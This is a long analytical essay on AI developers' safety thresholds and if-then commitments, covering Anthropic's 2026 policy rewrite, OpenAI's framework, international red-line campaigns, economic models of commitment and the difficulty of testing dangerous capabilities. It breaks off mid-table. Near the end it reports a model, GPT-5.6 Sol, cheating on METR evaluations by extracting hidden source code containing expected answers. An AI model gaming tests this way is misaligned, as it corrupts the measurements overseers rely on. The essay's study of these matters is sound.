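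A line may be in the right place even if nobody can provide the safeguards it requires. An engineer doesn't raise the weight limit on a bridge because its owner can't afford a stronger one. Likewise, if nobody can keep a dangerous model out of a hostile state's hands, the right response may be not to build it. Karnofsky answers that if one company stops and the others continue, the public may be little safer. The complaint about impossible safeguards therefore depends on the claim that rivals would carry on. He would still keep the demanding standard as a recommendation to the whole industry.

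### When the line depends on other people

Anthropic expected from the start that it might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. It hoped that by the time models reached those levels, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. By February 2026 it judged that governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth. A threshold based only on a model's abilities does not account for changes in political conditions, which may determine whether a pause would do any good.

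METR tried to allow for this in its 2023 description of these policies by suggesting an escape clause, which would let a developer depart from its commitment under stated conditions. If other developers' work was creating an unacceptable risk and there was no other way to prevent it, a company might in some cases continue scaling. It would first have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

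Karnofsky now thinks this required too much of evaluations and policymakers. A company in the grey zone could not honestly make the declaration, because it wouldn't know that the danger was immediate. If it did so anyway, he expects nobody would be alarmed and other developers would learn that they could drop inconvenient commitments.

According to Fortune, OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety framework left open the possibility of releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Such a clause keeps a company from holding back a model for no benefit, but it also lets the least careful competitor influence everyone else's standards.

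Karnofsky thinks a company might one day be right to pause alone. But he has very little confidence that he could specify the circumstances in advance, because they would include the political climate, the evidence available and who would believe it. This is an argument against triggers based only on capabilities, even if the author has judged those capabilities well. Its weakness is that companies help shape the political climate through their lobbying, public warnings and conduct, so a company that treats political will as fixed may be helping to keep it low.

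OpenAI has since proposed lines that the whole industry would share. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes limits on how far AI systems should surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. With common standards, a company would not fall behind for being careful. OpenAI also wants to adjust the limits as confidence in safety techniques grows, which suggests it doesn't think they can be fixed permanently now. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Until somebody settles those questions, a shared line depends on the cooperation that Anthropic hoped for and did not get.

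### Pressure to find that nothing has changed

The more a company stands to lose if its model crosses a threshold, the more it wants to find that the model hasn't. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model over one of Anthropic's higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, because its policy would then have required it to pause or slow down. He saw little public benefit in return. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough.

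He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Outsiders cannot easily check that, but his account of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for an insider to admit. His account could support two quite different reforms. A company could make the consequence less burdensome, as Anthropic did, or it could give the decision to somebody who doesn't bear that burden.

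If the pressure succeeds, the company leaves the written line in place but acts as though it were further away. A dispute over an OpenAI model shows how hard this is to detect. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused the company of omitting required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) when GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when High cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. The public evidence is consistent with either OpenAI choosing the convenient reading or the drafters having written an unclear sentence.

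There is also evidence against a strong version of this mechanism. OpenAI declared that Astra met its Critical threshold even though its framework required a halt to development. That requirement may have been less of a burden than it sounds, since OpenAI could arguably end the halt by specifying new safeguards. Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, less than nine months after making the consequences of meeting it milder. Karnofsky's account would predict this, but ordinary technical progress over the same months could also explain it.

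### Lines too vague to misplace

A critic needs some idea of where a line should be to show that it is misplaced. The right place depends on how much risk the line's author was prepared to accept, and developers rarely give a figure for that risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for a risk tolerance expressed as a number for severity multiplied by a number for probability. One developer's framework scored zero on this measure. It referred to capabilities that might "threaten national security" or pose "at-scale public safety risks", but gave no figures for the severity or probability of either. The paper also found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators about how much risk to accept.

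A hypothetical company might accept a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. A critic could then argue that the company's threshold allows ten times that risk and needs to move. The critic couldn't argue this if the company had referred only to "public safety risks", because almost any threshold is compatible with that phrase.

Safeguard requirements can be vague in the same way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

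The policies Karnofsky was criticising therefore already had some of the flexibility he wants. He argues that policies which look frustratingly vague can have a huge effect at the right company. He also accepts that this flexibility lets a company do nothing instead of the right thing.

### Few cases, each of them new

The economics of legal rules gives a more general reason to doubt early lines. Kaplow weighs the extra work of drafting a rule against the work it saves each time somebody applies it, and the drafting is more worthwhile when people will use the rule many times in similar cases.

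If a rule takes F extra days to write and saves c days each time somebody applies it, it makes up that time after F/c uses. For example, if careful drafting takes experts 300 extra days and saves three days per decision, the rule must be used for 100 decisions to make up the time. Drivers on a busy road would apply a speed limit that often within minutes, but a frontier developer may face only a few decisions under each threshold. The models will also differ in what they can do and how people use them, so the answer in one case may be a poor guide to the next.

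Kaplow looks beyond drafting costs, however, and finds that when people can cheaply work out how a rule applies to what they plan to do, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. This matters a great deal when the harm is a catastrophe, because a court that decides after an epidemic what precautions would have been reasonable is too late to protect the victims. A rule that prevented one epidemic would be worth almost any drafting cost.

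The small number of cases is only a weak objection to drawing lines early by itself. Their novelty is a bigger problem, because a rule that is easy to apply has little value if it leads to the wrong answer.

Kaplow separates the question of when lawmakers decide a law's content from how detailed the law should be. A legislature could write a complicated speed law in advance, with different limits for rain, fog and darkness. This law would catch fewer safe drivers and miss fewer dangerous ones than a single limit. AI developers could likewise add conditions to their thresholds, such as who has access to the model or whether rivals have a similar one. But extra detail only helps with circumstances that drafters already know about, such as fog.

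One way to avoid putting a line in the wrong place is to leave part of the requirement to somebody who will know more. *From Principles to Rules* separates two questions: how specific a requirement should be at most, and who should specify it. A legislature might set the general duty early and let a regulator set the threshold later.

### How early would a careful author draw the line?

Even an author who does everything right will usually put the line somewhere that later looks wrong. A simple calculation shows why, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any developer.

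In a simple model, capability is measured in years of progress. The person writing the line has a best guess for the level at which danger begins, and the uncertainty around that guess follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. Society loses one unit of benefit for each year the line comes too early and nine units for each year it comes too late.

Let p be the probability that danger begins before the line. Moving the line slightly later saves one unit per year if the danger is still ahead, which has probability 1 − p. It costs nine units per year if the danger has already begun, which has probability p. The author should stop moving the line when the two balance:

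9p = 1 − p, so p = 1/10.

The best line is therefore at the 10th percentile of the author's estimate. On a bell curve, that is 1.28s before the best guess. The expected loss there is (1 + 9) × 0.1755 × s, or about 1.76s, where 0.1755 is the height of the standard bell curve at that point.

If s is two years, the line belongs about 2.6 years before the best guess, and the expected loss is 3.5 units. Putting the line at the best guess would more than double the loss, to 8.0. The table shows how the answer changes with the uncertainty and the loss from being late.

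| Uncertainty (s) | Cost of a year too late | Best position for the line | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | At the best guess | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 9 | 1.3 years before it | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 9 | 2.6 years before it | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 99 | 4.7 years before it | 5.3 |

If s is two years and a year of lateness is nine times as bad as a year of earliness, the line comes too early nine times out of ten, by an average of about three years. People living under it will usually see a company accept costly restrictions on a model that turns out to be fairly safe. They may well decide the author was too strict, but given what the author knew, any other position would have been worse in expectation.

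This weakens one kind of evidence for Karnofsky's view. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections and then failed to find proof of high risk, which is what should usually happen when a line is deliberately cautious. But someone could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any early line, unless its author had written down beforehand how uncertain they were and how much worse they thought a late line would be than an early one.

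The calculation also supports part of his case. If the required response is a long pause, each year of being early does more harm. Raising that harm from one unit to three moves the best line to the 25th percentile, only about 1.3 years before the best guess. If an author chooses a line with a light response in mind and then attaches a very burdensome one, the line is too early, even by cautious standards.

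The calculation makes two assumptions that favour lines written years ahead. It assumes that danger begins at a definite point, contrary to the grey-zone argument, and that testers can tell exactly when a model reaches the line. If the tests instead have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the total uncertainty rises from 2 to 2.5 years. The best line then moves to 3.2 years before the best guess, so poor tests make a careful line look even stricter.

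People learn more as the danger approaches, so waiting to draw the line should help if they still count each year late as nine times as bad as each year early. If their uncertainty falls from two years to one, the expected loss under the best line halves, from 3.5 units to about 1.8. But a company with a valuable model ready to sell might count late and early years as equally bad, and would then put the line at its best guess. Society's expected loss would be 4.0 units, more than the 3.5 from a cautious line drawn earlier with twice the uncertainty.

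## Why commit in advance anyway?

Even a badly placed line drawn years in advance can work better than a decision made when the time comes, if the people deciding then have strong incentives to decide badly. Defenders of early commitments believe AI companies will have such incentives.

### Reasoning past the danger

By the time a company has to decide whether a finished model is too dangerous, it has already paid to train it. Customers want the model, a rival may be about to release its own, and many of the people deciding own shares in the company. The evidence of danger will probably be ambiguous, and even honest people under this pressure may accept a reassuring interpretation that they would have rejected two years earlier.

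METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the first detailed public case for these policies, illustrates how far expectations can move. One of its examples was AI that could automate AI research and so quickly lead to systems capable of causing human extinction. METR thought the protections might require major scientific advances, and suggested that a developer could commit to pausing indefinitely until those protections existed. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a delay at that point only in circumstances that depend on its rivals. This change is consistent with what a defender of early lines would say, that the precaution shrank as the capability came closer, but also with Karnofsky's likely reply that developers had learned how little pausing alone would achieve.

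*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers ask what conditions for pausing they would have written in 2020, and act as if they had written them. One condition is that AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have now met, or nearly met, every condition on its list, so companies should pause. But its author wrote the list after the events, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would have signed in 2020. Someone writing then might have been thinking of deception by a much more capable system.

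Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to find that no model had crossed a line shows that a written line doesn't remove commercial pressure. It may only shift the argument from whether a model is dangerous to whether it has crossed the line. But a company without a line faces the same commercial pressure, and it doesn't have to reconcile its decisions with a written commitment.

### How late would the late decision have to be?

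The illustrative line at the 10th percentile of its author's estimate had an expected loss of 1.76s, where s is the author's uncertainty in years and a year too late costs nine times as much as a year too early. Suppose another company draws no line. It sees perfectly when danger begins, but because of commercial pressure it stops b years afterwards, and so loses 9b. The fixed line does better if

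9b > 1.76s, or roughly b > 0.2s.

With s at two years, the line is the better choice if the company would otherwise stop more than 4.7 months late. That is surprisingly little self-deception, given that the line itself usually comes about three years too early. The table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Uncertainty (s) | Cost of a year too early | Cost of a year too late | Expected loss from the fixed line | The line wins if the company would be later than |
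|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 9 | 3.5 | 4.7 months |
| 1 year | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 2.3 months |
| 2 years | 3 | 9 | 7.6 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 1 | 99 | 5.3 | 3 weeks |

The third row applies to a line that triggers something very burdensome, such as a long pause. Discretion does better there, because the fixed line is better only if the company would otherwise act more than ten months late. For a catastrophe bad enough to justify the last row, a three-week delay is enough to favour the fixed line.

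No real company judges the danger perfectly. If the error in its judgement on the day has a standard deviation of six months, the fixed line does better once the company stops more than 3.5 months late on average, compared with 4.7 months if its judgement were perfect. With an error of ten and a half months, the line does as well as a company that is not late at all on average. But a company that knows its judgement is imprecise can leave a margin. If its error is a full year but it aims to stop at the 10th percentile of its own estimate, it can stop about fourteen months later than that before the fixed line does better. The case for discretion therefore depends on the company being both careful and well informed.

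These figures assume that the company obeys the line. If it obeys only half the time and otherwise stops a year late, as it would with no line, the expected loss is halfway between 3.5 and 9, or about 6.3, so an unreliable line is still better than none.

That changes if other people trust the line and relax. For example, regulators might wait and worried employees might stay quiet. If this makes the company a further seven months or so late whenever it ignores the line, the whole advantage disappears. A line that the company never obeys is then worse than no line. The result would improve, however, if the company ignored the line only when it had good evidence that the line was too early.

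Nobody has measured b or s for a real developer. Critics of early lines mostly argue that s is large, while defenders argue that b is, and both could be right. The calculation shows that poor foresight alone isn't enough to reject early lines, because the alternative also produces errors.

### A breach that other people can see

A developer can easily abandon a private intention because nobody else knows about it. METR wanted adoption of a responsible scaling policy to be a reliable signal that a developer would notice danger and respond. It says a good policy should let outsiders check that the developer is keeping its commitments and should guard against rushed or opaque changes to the policy. When commitments are public and can be checked, employees can object to a breach, rivals can judge whether the developer is matching their restraint, and governments can see when voluntary measures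 have failed.

Anthropic's history allows a rough comparison between a written promise and an unwritten one. According to Mowshowitz, many people believed in the company's early years that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, one of several critics he quotes, says Anthropic employees told him so in 2022 as a reason to worry less. When Anthropic's models later did advance the frontier, its defenders said it had never made such a promise, and outsiders had little in writing to show otherwise. When Anthropic weakened its written scaling policy in 2026, critics could quote the earlier versions, and newspapers reported the change as a retreat.

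Publication can also influence smaller decisions. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on why its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later proposed changes to those safeguards, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in the next update. He liked that this discouraged risk-increasing changes without forbidding them. But the effect doesn't require a fixed line, and he cites it partly to support the new policy's Risk Reports.

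In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Chris Painter of METR welcomed Anthropic's plans for more transparent reporting but warned that, without a fixed line, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Each report could describe slightly more risk than the last and still seem acceptable.

Critics can notice a breach and still fail to prevent it, as happened with the 2026 change. Public anger may also fall on the wrong company. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view had never taken safety seriously. If reputations work that way, every developer has a reason to promise as little as possible.

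### Getting the safeguards built

A stated target can lead a company to work toward it even if the company never has to stop. Karnofsky recalls that this hope didn't depend on ironclad commitments, since it would be enough for a company to find it embarrassing to miss a standard it had publicly connected with safety.

He again uses the example of Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, which a research team couldn't have put in place alone. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into systems that serve customers, and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff had to deal with complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, decide which customers could have exemptions, and get the same protections running on partners' platforms. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and one officer had the job of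 coordinating the work.

In his paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams, including security and interpretability, had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. He also argues that many different dangers call for the same protections, so strong security for model weights would probably be useful against a risk that nobody had thought of. This partly answers the problem of foresight, since a company that draws a line around the wrong danger may still build a safeguard it needs.

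*RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, makes a similar argument about triggers. Hubinger thinks most dangerous capabilities will rise together, so it shouldn't matter much which of them a developer measures. If the capabilities don't rise together, he suggests that developers change course. A joint rise would make thresholds much easier to place, but only if the capabilities arrive close together. If two arrived a year apart, a threshold set for the first would be much too early for the second.

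However, a company can publish a target without threatening to stop. Anthropic's 2026 policy does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Karnofsky prefers such goals as long as they are achievable, though he calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments. Mowshowitz doubts it will be, because he expects aspirations to help but not to create the same fear of looking terrible.

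The jailbreak work can't show whether Karnofsky or Mowshowitz is right, because it had both features they think matter. The goal was achievable, and failure would have affected releases. A fair test would need an expensive Roadmap goal with no penalty for missing it, and a record of whether Anthropic met it on time.

### Agreeing before anyone has the capability

People find it easier to agree on a restriction before they know who will have to bear it. Karnofsky's 2024 paper explains why an if-then commitment can also appeal to people who disagree about when the triggering capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon also expect to get important safeguards soon, while sceptics think they are agreeing to little more than running some tests.

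METR made the same case for responsible scaling policies. Provided the evaluations were accurate, development would stop if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if the fears proved exaggerated.

Hubinger also argued that companies and governments would accept these policies more readily because the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and they are "much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than realized present value". He contrasted the policies with calls for an immediate pause, which he thought too vague for a government to act on. He said advocates who had a condition in mind for ending a pause could ask developers to add it to their policies. He also hoped voluntary commitments would lead to law, because governments are good at dealing with the few companies that ignore a standard most of their industry has accepted.

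Early agreement is easy because the company has not yet had to give anything up, but that is also a reason to distrust the agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies promise expensive safety measures for later and "renege as soon as the bill comes due", and that he can recall only one exception. Early agreement is therefore most useful if something makes it binding before the company has to give anything up.

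Law could do that, but legislators have so far mostly left the choice of thresholds to the developers. In comments reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas attributes the failure of stricter if-then rules to become law to changing political will, limited adoption by other companies, and the fact that sensible, crisp thresholds were "extremely hard" to specify years in advance. He sees a partial success for voluntary policies in this last problem, because companies discovered it before a legislature had made it permanent.

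### The campaigns for international red lines

Some advocates want governments to agree on the limits instead. In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories to the resulting statement. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University.

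IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines. It would rule out any AI system that:

- can duplicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- acts to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- makes it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
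- can carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The first line forbids an ability, so a model could cross it without copying itself. The second forbids conduct, and the word "unduly" leaves most of the decision to whoever enforces it. The fourth may already have been crossed. Whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows the forbidden ability depends on what counts as equivalent harm, and no international body has the job of deciding that.

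The signatories wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, and wanted reliable tests in place before there was a meaningful risk of crossing a line. In IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they asked developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. The dialogues' fifth meeting, in London in 2026, produced another declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

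A broader campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories that week. The campaign later listed over 300, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories also include employees of companies that a treaty would restrict, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

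The text attracted so many signatures partly because it doesn't specify where the lines should go. The organisers give examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on systems that people can't shut down, but they don't endorse any specific line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This is a sensible way to start a negotiation, but it means the signatures are evidence of support for having lines and very little evidence of agreement on where to put them.

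The organisers' more detailed plan is also less ambitious than the headline demand. By the end of 2026, they hope for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments that starts them. Their account of progress up to mid-2026 lists contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and six workshops where the same six risk areas kept coming up. It includes no new agreement between governments on a particular threshold.

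The campaign cites earlier treaties as evidence that rivals can agree. Most of its examples, such as the conventions on chemical weapons and landmines, cover weapons that countries already had, which counts somewhat against the idea that countries have to agree before a weapon exists. The 2005 UN declaration on human cloning is closer to AI because it tried to rule out something nobody was known to have done, but it isn't binding.

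### Three economic models of commitment

Economists have studied when it helps to restrict one's own future choices, mostly for governments and central banks. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-meaning government can benefit from a binding rule. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government doesn't want houses there and says it won't pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build. The government's best choice changes because people act on what they expect it to do, a problem called time inconsistency.

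The model assumes that people correctly predict what the government will do and that the government can't bind itself. It fits an AI company in one important respect. A company that promises to pause gets benefits beforehand, such as idealistic recruits and patience from regulators, so it has less reason to keep the promise when the time comes to pause. Anyone who reasoned like Kydland and Prescott's homebuilders would have foreseen this and given the promise little weight from the start. But everyone in the model knows the best policy, so we can learn little from it about a rule that turns out to be wrong.

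Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models commitment when unforeseen shocks can occur. In the model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule her, but only by accepting a penalty fixed in advance. In normal times, overruling her isn't worth the penalty. When a shock is extreme, she gives the government enough of what it wants that it doesn't overrule her. The best penalty is greater than zero but finite, because it lets the government keep most of the benefit of commitment and still respond to an emergency.

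Suppose an AI company would lose trust worth 5 units by breaking a safety commitment. It will keep the commitment when breaking it would gain 3 units, and break it when breaking it would gain 20. This works well if the smaller gain is an everyday temptation and the larger one is a real emergency. But a very valuable model might offer a gain of 20 in ordinary commercial conditions. Whether the company breaks the commitment depends on how much it wants to, which may have little to do with whether it should. The company also can't set the penalty in advance, as Lohmann's government can, because the penalty depends on how angry other people become.

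In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006) consider a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but may also have good reasons to spend more. Nobody else can verify those reasons, so a rule that allows extra spending "only when necessary" would be useless. Under certain conditions, the best rule is a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom above it. If the temptation is strong compared with the variation in genuine need, the person should accept less freedom.

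The savings model fits a developer's private evidence well, because outsiders usually can't tell whether the company has a good reason to relax a safeguard. The equivalent of minimum saving would be a set of safeguards that the company keeps whatever it concludes about a particular AI model, and it could choose to do more. The comparison fits less well in two other respects. The person saving knows the range of needs that might arise, whereas the companies that wrote the 2023 policies didn't know what circumstances they would face. And something outside the person's control enforces the minimum, but a company can rewrite a voluntary policy.

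### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of the February 2026 rewrite say that Anthropic had only ever appeared to make a commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. But in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he recalls Anthropic employees telling him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some told him the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its systems from state-backed hackers.

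Each side can quote the documents in its support. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic called it a "public commitment to a concrete framework" and said in the same sentence that the framework would evolve. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. The second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz reads this as an emergency exception, much narrower than a policy of holding back only if rivals do.

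Hubinger's 2023 comments have become the main piece of evidence. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, he answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the passage committing the company to pause. He called complaints of this sort "exceedingly lazy". Mowshowitz says that Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would eventually force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether that would happen, which had fallen to about 0% by April 2026.

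Hubinger replies that he was defending the clarity of the lines and never claimed Anthropic wouldn't move them. He also says his case for these policies always depended on governments turning them into regulation. Since he now thinks this is very unlikely, he accepts that people should put less weight on the original plan. His first point is a fair reading of the exchange, because the complaint was about clarity. But someone who asks when a company will pause presumably wants to know what it will do, and they can't learn that from a clear line the company can remove.

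Karnofsky denies that the policy could be revised at will, pointing out that the change took a year of work. He says he always expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that before joining Anthropic he had written about escape clauses and presented regulation as the goal. Habryka largely accepts that Karnofsky himself was consistent. Karnofsky regrets that the original policy so strongly suggested a unilateral commitment, but he is surprised that so few critics have said exactly who promised what, and who made important decisions because of those promises.

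Thomas concedes that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they proved to be. He thinks this showed poor judgement, including his own. He accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people worried about safety, though he thinks the talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more. He still considers the new policy an improvement.

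The critics don't all want Anthropic to go back to the old rules. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company responsible for having made the promise. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change openly, before it had to break a commitment in order to release a model. He thinks it should now say it is "intending" to do things, not "committed" to them.

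On this evidence, Anthropic kept to the letter of a policy it had the right to amend, but withdrew a promise that its own staff had encouraged people to rely on. How much harm this did is harder to establish, because most of the evidence that people relied on the promise comes from memories of private conversations.

In 2023, a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* suggested that developers avoid the confusion by publishing separate policies for what they would do alone and what they would do under an agreement with other companies or governments. Anthropic adopted a version of this in 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. If it had done so at the start, fewer people would have misunderstood what it was promising, but it might have found it harder to recruit the people who joined because of the promise.

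## Can anyone tell when a line has been crossed?

A company that intends to keep a safety commitment still has to recognize when the commitment applies. It has to turn the threshold's wording into a test, score a model on it, and decide what the score means. The test may measure something easier to measure than the real danger. The score may depend as much on how the testers ran the test as on what the model can do. Two honest people may draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

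Thresholds rarely name a test that would show when they have been crossed. METR advises many companies on their policies, and Painter (2025) reports in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that these companies often ask which specific evaluations can stand in for each threshold. They also ask whether existing tests show that a model adds danger, or only that it can do what people could already do with a search engine.

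### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

As Karnofsky's example showed, a low score on an easy written test can rule a dangerous capability out, but a high score doesn't rule it in. Some illustrative numbers show how such a test loses its value as models improve. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous model passes a quick written test 99% of the time. At first, only 20% of harmless models pass. If a model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 10% to about 0.1%. If it passes, the chance rises to

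(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 35%.

Models then improve until 90% of the harmless ones pass as well. A pass now raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 11%, so testers learn almost nothing from it. A failure would still be reassuring, but hardly any model fails.

Painter said in early 2025 that the safety case for existing models was an inability argument, meaning that the models weren't good enough to be dangerous. To make this argument properly, a developer has to give the model harder and harder tasks until it starts failing. He warned that a company can easily end up publishing exploratory results without ever finding the point where the model fails.

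Painter also thought the limit was getting harder to find. For a benchmark called RE-Bench, METR wrote AI research tasks meant to take a human expert eight hours. The models of the time did about as well as people in their first two hours, and he expected that models might soon master tasks of that length, which can take months to write. He suggested that developers of AI research tests might have to look at how much a company uses its own models, or at incident reports. In biology, researchers were already moving to trials with people in real laboratories.

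### The wet-lab trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

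The participants worked on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to pick. The models ran without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

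Four people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). But the group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

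Suppose that "significantly help", the phrase in Anthropic's threshold, means at least doubling a novice's chance of success. The interval includes a doubling, but it also includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, so we can't tell from it whether the models had crossed the line.

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. Success was rarer than that, so they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance would have required about 630 people, roughly four times as many as took part.

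The design could also have made the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, so even a high success rate wouldn't have shown that a novice could do the whole job. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might put in more effort, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

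The models were also out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 partway through. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person three hours, and that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve. These estimates are for software rather than biology, but they show that the models had clearly improved.

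This delay matters more when a trial finds that an old model gives no dangerous help, because its successors may still be dangerous. A finding that the old model does give such help probably applies to its successors too, since they are likely to be at least as capable. A slow study can therefore show that the newest models have a dangerous capability, but it can't show that they lack it, which a developer needs to show before releasing a model without extra safeguards.

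A faster kind of study produced a very different result in the same month. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). If "significantly help" means doubling a novice's success, the models crossed the line in the computer study, but the laboratory result leaves it unclear whether they did. Laboratory work is closer to the danger Anthropic and OpenAI describe, so that result should count for more, but their thresholds don't specify which kind of study to use.

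### A measure with a ceiling

A computer can run tests of software and research skills quickly, but the tests become less informative as models solve the hardest tasks. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined by how long the task takes a skilled person. Estimating it requires some tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR struggled to put an upper limit on its ability and gave an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who insisted that "extremely noisy" was a literal description of the estimate.

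METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made the measurement less reliable, because METR's estimate depends on how the testers count these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
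|---|---|---|
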